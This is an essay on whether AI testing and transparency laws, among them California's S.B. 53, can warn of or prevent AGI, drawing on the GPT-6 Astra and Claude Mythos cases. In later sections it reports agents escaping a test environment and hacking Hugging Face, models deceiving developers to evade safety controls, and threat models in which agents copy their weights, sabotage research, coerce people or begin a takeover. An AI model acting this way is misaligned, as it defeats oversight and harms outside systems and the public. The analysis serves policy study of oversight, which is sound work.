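# Whether testing and transparency rules could detect or prevent artificial general intelligence

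## What the rules regulate and what detecting AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have said they intend to build it. No legislature has settled what the term means. Laws passed in the last few years deal with "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and mostly require developers to assess these models for dangers and publish how they manage the risks. Whether such rules could show that AGI is coming, or keep anyone from building it, depends on which stages of a model's development and use they cover, and on what counts as detecting AGI.

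A testing rule requires someone, usually the developer, to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. This is usually called pre-deployment testing when it must happen before outside users get the model. A transparency rule requires the developer to publish or report information such as its safety plan, test results, serious incidents and its own internal use of a model. Neither kind of rule alone gives an official a veto. A licensing rule does, because a company may not train or release a model until an authority approves. If officials do nothing, the model can go ahead under a testing or transparency rule but not under a licensing rule.

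OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS. The rules that passed were milder. All nine texts in the comparison share four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and mitigate them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter California bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024.

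### One model from chips to updates

Regulators' options change over the life of a model, as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, shows. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Before training begins, a regulator can ask who owns the chips, how many there are and who rents time on them, and a government can still block construction or the sale and export of the chips. S.B. 1047 would have put duties on the providers of computing power as well as on developers, but California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which did become law, bind only developers. The drawback of acting this early is that there is no model to test.

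Just before training starts, a regulator can ask for the planned amount of computation and the safety plan, and a licensing authority could refuse permission to train. Refusal has the fewest drawbacks at this stage, because the company has not yet spent the computation and there is no capable system to steal or misuse. However, the official has only a forecast of what the model would be able to do.

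Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. These are the first versions anyone can test. A regulator could ask for test results at agreed intervals, and halting training at a checkpoint would prevent the later, more capable version from being built. Other AI models might also help people supervise the training. OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

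Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not a public release follows. It gets less attention than release and probably deserves more. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists and when products put it to wide use, and they expect the first to happen inside the developer. (Language models drafted most of the report, which comes from the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it.) If they are right, AGI, if it comes, would exist for some time as an in-house tool. A regulator could ask what work the model does there, which systems it can reach and what has gone wrong. At that stage the company can still end the internal use, cancel the release or even delete the model, but it is too late to prevent the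 model from being built, and a thief could already copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

Testing before release overlaps with internal use. OpenAI determined before launch that Astra might reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous abilities. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing. A regulator could ask for the results of such tests, for access to run its own, or for an outside evaluator. If it had the legal power, it could still block the model's public release. In the United States, developers provide this access voluntarily. CSIS lists agreements between the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers, and describes a June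 2026 federal order that lets participating companies offer their models for testing before release.

In one survey, experts supported testing more strongly than notifying a government. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 possible practices on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Assessing risks before deployment averaged 1.9. Notifying a state actor before deployment averaged 0.9, which was among the five lowest scores but still indicated agreement.

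At release, the main questions are who gets the model and with what restrictions. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes releasing the model first to a limited set of organisations, then within days to paying subscribers and developers. The launch version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks such as creating proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that a flaw can be attacked. A regulator could ask for a staged release like this one, or for customer screening. Access can still be cut off after release as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. A directive cannot recall downloaded copies of a model once the developer has published its weights.

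Updates can change what a model does without a new training run, so earlier test results may no longer hold. OpenAI planned from the start to loosen Astra's cyber safeguards for some users within weeks, and it shipped an experimental feature that lets the model keep searchable notes across long coding sessions. A regulator could ask for new tests after each important change and could block the update or suspend the service. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 13.7% of respondents disagreed with treating updates like new models, which made it one of the more contested items. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the "kill switch" of S.B. 1047, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely.

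### Warning, recognition and prevention

People who ask whether rules could "catch" AGI may have any of three aims in mind. Warning means having good evidence that AGI is close before it exists. Recognition means establishing that a particular existing system is AGI. Prevention means that nobody builds it.

A rule can provide warning, recognition or prevention of AGI without providing all three. If a law required companies to report each quarter how much of their research AI systems carry out, officials might get a clear warning but have no power to act on it. A strict cap on training computation might prevent AGI without anybody ever recognising it or knowing how close it had been. A perfect test that developers ran only on finished models would identify AGI but give no warning. The result could still lead to a decision to keep AGI off the market, which has some value, but prevention in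 the strict sense would have failed because AGI would already exist.

The three aims also have different requirements. Preventing AGI requires an authority that can intervene at the level of chips, at the start of training, or at a checkpoint. Warning of it requires measurements that change before it arrives. Recognizing it requires a definition, which is difficult to settle.

### Four definitions and their dates

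Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related concepts in current use. Four kinds of definition are enough to show how much the date when AGI would be said to arrive depends on the wording.

The economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Laboratory tests can't establish whether a system meets this definition, because it depends on what happens in jobs and firms. AGI would therefore be recognised late, on a date that depended on how fast employers adopted the technology. Small differences in wording also change forecasts a great deal. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues review, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could outperform humans at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts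 are old by the standards of the field and may well prove far too late.

A cognitive definition compares the system with a person and ignores its economic effects. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Following a leading psychological theory of human ability, it splits intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory. By this measure, AGI had not arrived with GPT-5 in 2025, and one weak domain could delay it for years even if the others improved quickly.

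Benchmark definitions name a test and a pass mark. Forecasts based on them give the most precise dates, and usually the earliest. The forecasting site Metaculus has to define AGI by criteria that somebody can verify. In 2020, its community's median forecast was about 2070, and by early 2026 it had fallen to about 2033. Sarma and colleagues warn that criteria narrow enough to verify are also easier to meet, which probably makes such forecasts too early for broader ideas of AGI.

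People also make up definitions of AGI for the occasion. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, when AI could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that the company would not have to keep its value. Fortune (2026) pointed out that few AI researchers accept that measure. By Huang's reckoning, AGI already existed when the argument over Astra began six months later.

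### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In its launch post, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and claims top results in software engineering, science and professional work, along with a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further. Axios reported that he told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him as also calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". His firmest claim to reporters, quoted by Information Age, was that in a couple of years people would look back and place the creation of AGI at "about this time", perhaps with this model.

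Huang dropped the qualifications. On 6 September he announced on X that AGI had arrived, on Nvidia's hardware.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, did not agree. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* praises the model as a "step-function change" in what frontier systems can do. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove this. The puzzles have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. Astra also achieved its near-perfect score using supporting software that relied on context-management features designed by OpenAI. With the plain interface that ARC Prize gives every model, it scored 62.7%, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles with that interface.

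Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, objected to Huang's announcement on other grounds. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang, as head of Nvidia, had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. Using ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro before Astra appeared, argues that high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, are no evidence of flexibility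 in the real world, and that the word "general" always referred to that flexibility.

Marcus's first reaction to Astra, quoted by the forum member gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that it looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. The complaint against him is that he used too demanding a standard for AGI. He had helped develop the ten-domain definition of 2025, yet in September he argued from the ten criteria, several of which, in Forrester's view, look more like superintelligence (AI far beyond people across most fields) than AGI. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, since Huang still had not said what he meant.

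The Spanish AI pioneer López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, called the statements by OpenAI's executives a marketing strategy to attract investment. He may be right about the motive, but the statements could still be true. The bigger difficulty for a regulator is that little of the dispute was about Astra itself. ARC Prize, Marcus and OpenAI could all accept that the model was a real advance and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, and no further test result would have settled that.

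Something similar seems to have happened in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring AGI achieved. According to *Why there is no AGI*, in the personal newsletter natlikethat, the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. If that account is right, two firms with strong reasons to define AGI, and lawyers to do it, chose to rely on a date instead.

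### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

More than a year before Astra, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such disputes can't be satisfactorily resolved. They published *AGI is not a milestone* in AI Snake Oil in 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had set off an earlier round of the same debate. The Manhattan Project, they argue, had a real milestone because nobody could doubt the atomic bomb's explosion and its effect on the war was immediate. They think AGI will have neither property, so a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers.

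They consider each kind of definition in turn. If AGI means a certain economic impact, it describes the state of the world, which nobody can determine by examining a system in a laboratory. For instance, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large medical experiments on people. If AGI means humanlike understanding, nobody knows how to observe it, and machines keep passing the tests meant to stand in for it. If it means a benchmark score, developers will train towards the benchmark and may produce a system that does well on it but poorly at real work. They conclude that a system can only be called AGI in retrospect, since people care about AGI for its effects, and those effects depend on choices made after release. Brockman, who is on the other side of the debate, concedes much the same thing when he talks about looking back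 in a couple of years.

They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people grant by letting a system act. They think people can still decide what a model may access and who oversees it, however capable it becomes.

Some of the essay is dated. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, but in OpenAI's own demonstration, its launch video for Astra, the model books a tennis court and does several other tasks. Their point about definitions does not depend on how good the models are, and events in September 2026 supported it well. Their claim that nothing urgent follows is weaker. It relies on technology spreading slowly through an economy, as electricity did over decades, but a dangerous ability can do harm long before most firms have adopted the technology. They allow an exception for recursive self-improvement,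 in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. They write that they could be wrong about this and that early warning of it is therefore important. They also say that no definition of AGI captures it, since AGI and recursive self-improvement could each come without the other.

Sarma and colleagues give a reply close to that exception. They argue that regulators do not need to know the date of AGI if they can track specific abilities, some of which may become dangerous before any system counts as general. The RAND team wants observable triggers and gives two examples: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and automating more than half of AI research. Reaching either would be a reason to drop plans that assume AGI is far away.

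Astra's release is decent evidence for this reply. OpenAI held the model back for extra testing and restricted what the public version would do because of a threshold for cyberattacks. The AGI label played no part in either decision. The White House had responded similarly in the spring. It had been hostile to regulation, but it briefly explored government review of models before release after Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

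A list of capability thresholds can provide warning, provided that tests can detect the abilities in question. According to the RAND report, however, the broad real-world capabilities of greatest concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory. Preventing AGI would still require a definition of it, because someone would have to specify which combination of abilities must never exist together in one system.

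### What the enacted laws measure instead

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by using proxies. CSIS finds that American bills on frontier models often determine which developers are covered by setting a high threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, together with a criterion based on the cost of that compute or the developer's revenue. The duties then concern catastrophic risk, which the current state bills define as harm above a threshold of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European Union sets a lower compute threshold, can designate smaller models directly, and includes harms such as violations of rights.

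Training compute is the only one of these proxies that provides information about a model before it exists, which makes it attractive for warning and prevention. It is also a crude measure. Sarma and colleagues note that the same amount of compute can produce different abilities, that companies may design around a threshold, and that outsiders often cannot verify the figures. Revenue identifies firms that can afford compliance but does not measure what their models can do.

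Catastrophic risk comes closest to the worry behind AGI, particularly since most of the American bills include loss of control over AI alongside weapons and cyberattacks. But it is a category of harm, and a narrow system that excelled at designing pathogens would fall under it more clearly than a broad one that could do most office work. None of the four common duties depends on how general a model is. A developer whose system met every current definition of AGI would have to publish a framework, assess the risks and put mitigations in place, as it would for any other frontier model.

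## The case that testing and disclosure give useful warning

The people behind California's law wanted developers to publish what they know about their own models, so that legislators would have better evidence for later laws. They did not claim that the law would identify AGI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning. Governor Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed S.B. 1047. It describes AGI as an "uncertain variable" and notes that experts disagree about how to define it, whether anyone can build it and how long that would take. The law could still provide warning if this approach works.

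### The evidence dilemma

Legislators who act early, on little evidence, may write rules that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, harm may occur before they act, especially if AI abilities improve in sudden jumps. The California group took this "evidence dilemma" from an international report by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Legislating early and waiting both looked risky in 2025. Experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there was some evidence for each view. Bommasani and colleagues described the methods for testing models as "nascent and ad hoc", so a legislature that wrote particular tests into law would probably have locked in poor ones. But they also wrote that in just the three months between their March draft and the final version in June, evidence had grown that AI could help novices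 with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that people might lose control of it.

Supporters of disclosure rules argue that policy can produce the missing evidence about AI risks. If developers have to publish their safety plans and test results, and report what goes wrong, legislators can see which risks are growing before they choose stricter rules. A pointless disclosure rule would also do less harm than a badly designed ban, because it would waste some staff time rather than potentially block useful work for years.

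Deciding whether to believe what the companies publish is harder. Bommasani and colleagues point to tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies, which documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting important data in public. They say they do not attribute the same motives to AI developers, but they conclude that the state should rely on the companies' expertise and have somebody else check their claims, which they call "trust but verify". Outside evaluators can check test results, employees can report what a company leaves out, and incident reports can show what the tests missed.

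They also reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. AGI does not exist yet, so it has no record of harm, and a legislature that required such a record would get no warning.

The report's own examples show how disclosure can give warning. In February 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7, the document published with the model, reported a "substantial probability" that the company's next model would need stricter safeguards. At the time, Anthropic required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks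 and that a revision within a few months might reach the critical level. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

In each case, a test of one model served as a forecast about the next. I think this is the best argument that testing can give warning, and it does not require a test that can detect AGI.

Developers release new models every few months, and reports that measured the same abilities each time would show officials how quickly the remaining gaps were closing. But all three warnings were voluntary, and each company chose its own tests and thresholds.

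Other companies disclosed much less. A Stanford University group studied 13 companies and found that only three regularly produced incident reports and that the 13 companies' average transparency score had fallen over the year (CalMatters, 2025). Bommasani belongs to that group, so its findings are not independent support for his argument, but they suggest that voluntary disclosure was getting worse as the models improved.

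*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by a team at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere, restates the argument after a year of S.B. 53. Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, co-led the first and helped write the second. The second report is therefore closer to the designers' own account than to an outside review. Its main new evidence is that risks that were hypothetical in 2025 have since been documented, including cases where models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases.

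Some people who are wary of regulation also support mandated transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

### What developers have to disclose

S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the duties, which apply roughly from a model's planning to its use.

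A large developer must first publish a framework, and review it every year, explaining how the company assesses catastrophic risks, at what thresholds it acts, which safeguards it applies and how it uses national and international standards. The law leaves the thresholds to the company, an approach the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a lighter touch that lets companies fill in the requirements as best practices develop. Officials looking for warning can learn from the framework which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it has promised to do about them.

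Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say whether an independent third party was involved, though it can comply by reporting that none was.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Late amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This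 makes the reports less useful as warnings, since a near miss can reveal a new ability just as well as an accident can.

Finally, the law protects whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, they have to provide internal channels for such reports, and employees can sue. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection. (Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.)

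Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. The act was originally quite different from California's law, but the amendment brought the two into line, with some remaining differences, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The act helps people follow a company over time because, when a change to a model leads the developer to revise its framework, the developer must publish the new version and justify the changes within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

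Illinois went further with S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026 even though the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits begin in January 2028.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only summaries.

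| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, voluntary |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | To the AI Office |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Public | To the AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
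| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois duty as a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. In the European evaluation, an outside evaluator tests the model itself. Only this kind of test would be likely to discover an ability that the company missed.

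### Claude Mythos Preview

Supporters of testing have a good example in Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the reported software discoveries of spring 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the model completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

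Ten attempts is a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result does not establish how reliable the model was. The test was still precise enough for the decision Anthropic faced, because an attacker can try again. Even at a success rate of 7%, twenty independent attempts would give roughly a three in four chance of at least one success, though a real target might notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out, which would lower that figure.

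On a long task, a measure that counts only completed attempts will generally give late warning. Suppose all 32 steps of the attack were equally hard and independent of each other. A model that completed the attack 30% of the time would succeed at about 96% of individual steps. A model that succeeded at 90% of steps would complete only about 3% of attacks, and would most likely score 0 out of 10. Officials who saw only completed attacks might conclude that the weaker model posed no threat, although a modest improvement would let it match the stronger one. If the evaluators also published how far each attempt got, officials could see that the model was close to succeeding. Real attacks have easy and hard steps, so the exact figures would differ.

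The government responded quickly by the usual standards, issuing the federal order on voluntary testing in June. CSIS says that recent advances in capabilities have renewed attention to AI risks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation and international meetings have shifted to investment and adoption. Tests revealed an ability before it was widely available, and policymakers who had shown little interest in the subject began to pay attention, which is close to what the California group had hoped for.

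### Why Mythos is weaker evidence for AGI

The Mythos evaluators were looking for a specific ability and could check the result, such as whether an exploit worked or a simulated attack reached its last step. There is no agreed point at which a system counts as AGI, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra showed. A test like the one for Mythos could warn that AI systems were approaching a particular ability that people associate with AGI, such as completing a software project of several weeks. To conclude that AGI itself was close, someone would have to combine many such results and decide how much weight each deserves.

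Anthropic was also willing to look for the ability, publish what it found and accept the commercial cost of restricting access. No law required the restriction. S.B. 53 was already in force, but Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that the law does not prohibit deployment or require independent audits. The laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect, and British law does not require developers to let the AI Security Institute test their models.

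Under S.B. 53, a less careful company with the same model would have had to publish a framework and, at release, a report with the results of its assessments. If it had tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and reported the results honestly, the public would have received much the same warning, but on the day of release instead of before it. If its framework set a high threshold and its tests were superficial, it could have released the model with a reassuring report and might well have complied with the law. The Mythos case is good evidence that testing can give warning, but much weaker evidence that the existing rules would make a reluctant company give it.

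Supporters reasonably reply that officials do not need every company to be open, because the leading developers tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other. One candid developer near the front can therefore warn officials about the others, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A legal duty to publish also makes it harder for that developer to become less candid when competition increases. But if a secretive company took a long lead, the published reports would no longer cover the most advanced abilities.

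Verification would help, but it is less developed than rules that rely on trusting companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's Attorney General.

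California has since begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws, S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. They set up a register of auditors and a voluntary tier of state-approved verification organisations. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take on work where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. However, neither law requires a developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

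Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote A.B. 1405, told reporters that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports her concern and a letter from more than 200 researchers and evaluators who want standards for independent evaluation. The conflict would be particularly awkward for warnings about AGI. An evaluator who finds a broken safeguard can point to it, but one who thinks a model is close to matching people across most work has to defend that judgment against a client that may have a lot of money at stake.

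### The first year of S.B. 53

The public has the frameworks and release reports that the law requires. Much of this is not new. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, acknowledges in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that the major developers already published frameworks. It adds that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, and that mandatory, standardised reports should fix this. So far, the law has probably made the most difference for companies that had disclosed little and for any that might otherwise have stopped disclosing.

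Developers and members of the public submit incident reports through a confidential portal. From 2027, the law requires the office to produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. During the first year, then, outsiders could not use the reports to see whether incidents were becoming more frequent or more serious, a possible sign of more capable models.

The year's most alarming disclosures came by other routes. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)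 cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta brought two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, both based on law much older than S.B. 53. He also alleges that nobody knows the true extent of the problem because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, including detailed technical and independent reports. The spokesperson also said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

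S.B. 53 may not have obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, but the complaint is about unauthorised access to computer systems. The category for deceiving the developer might cover some of the agents' behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The company would have little reason to ask for this if the law already required it.

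Ziosi and the Carnegie team call S.B. 53 a "critical first step" and list three things that California still needs: a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The first two were supposed to verify what companies say. Full automation of AI research is the development most likely to shorten the time between a warning and AGI, and S.B. 53 was designed around releases and incidents, not to measure that automation.

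Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that address all three. Companies would undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and they would have to report more kinds of incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations also include powers to shut models down and to limit how AI is used to build better AI. None of this is law yet. The legislature does not return until 7 December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which argues for the plan.

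As the California group had predicted, new evidence about AI risks led the state to consider stricter rules within months. But most of that evidence came from voluntary company disclosures, outside investigations and an Attorney General's subpoena. Relatively little seems to have come from the reports that S.B. 53 requires.

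## The case that rules tied to release come too late

California's release reports and the federal government's voluntary tests both come late in a model's development, so anyone who wants warning of AGI would probably have to look earlier. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that serious harm could occur before a release test has any effect. METR is one of the outside organisations that test frontier models, and it had helped to establish the practice it was criticising.

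### Harm before release

Testing before sale suits most products because the main danger is to the customer. Bad brakes, for example, don't hurt anyone while the car is still in the factory. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while its developer still keeps it in-house, and METR describes three ways this could happen.

One risk before release is that somebody could steal the model's weights and use them without the developer's safeguards. Deciding not to release the model does little to prevent this. METR points out that training is therefore much harder to reverse than use, since withdrawing a model ends the risks from its use but not the risk of theft. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes the same argument and cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. However, Meta had already been sharing LLaMA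 with researchers, so the leak is weaker evidence about theft from a well-guarded server.

Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that the public probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems. If a company uses a model internally for six months and tests it just before release, the test comes too late to prevent anything that went wrong in those six months.

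METR also worries that AI agents, models that take actions on their own, might pursue goals nobody intended. They could sabotage research, copy their weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. METR thought this could happen even during training. This was the most speculative of the three dangers in January 2025, but it looks less so since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Nobody has shown, however, that those agents had any lasting goal of their own.

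These dangers need checks at different times. Security has to be in place before there are weights worth stealing, limits on staff use have to start when staff get access, and monitoring for misbehaviour has to start during training. METR therefore recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training it, testing it for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, securing its weights, and monitoring what agents do inside the company. It also wants developers to disclose their policies for unreleased models and to protect whistleblowers much better.

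METR calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure", since it can prevent criminals from using a model's public interface for cyberattacks, or stop knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading widely. But it objects that developers and evaluators treated unreleased models as safe.

### Models that stay inside

METR was mainly concerned with the period between training and release. Three months later, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models can deceive the people who test them, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that this period might grow or never end. Like the RAND report, the paper starts from the fact that a new model exists inside its developer first, and it gives an economic reason for keeping it there. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that can do part of their job helps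 the company build a better model, which can do more of the job, so the leading company may pull further ahead. Selling access would give competitors the same help. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to use a growing number of systems only internally, some perhaps for as long as they are in service.

The claim that some models will never be released is a forecast, and the evidence since it was made is mixed. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public for months, but its stated concern was misuse. OpenAI has acknowledged having an internal-only research model, but it began selling access to GPT-6 Astra within days of the first limited release. Companies also have a strong reason to sell their best models, because they need a great deal of revenue to pay for chips. If Stix and colleagues are right, though, a developer could build AGI and use it for years without triggering a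 release test.

Release rules might even make this worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that a delay widens the gap between the models a company uses and those the public can see. In the post's account, an AI takeover could begin when a company uses a model internally to develop a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on. The catastrophe might not occur until the successor is in public use, but by then it could be too late to intervene, because the successor may be able to pass the safety test and may be too useful for anyone to give up. The best chance to intervene would have been while the company was using the first model internally.

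The longer a company waits to release a model, the larger the gap between what its staff can use and what the public can use. Suppose the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months. If a company releases each model three months after its staff start using it, the staff have a model that can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as the public's newest model can. With a nine-month delay, the ratio is about 2.8. If the internal model also speeds up research, the doubling time shrinks and the same delay produces a larger gap.

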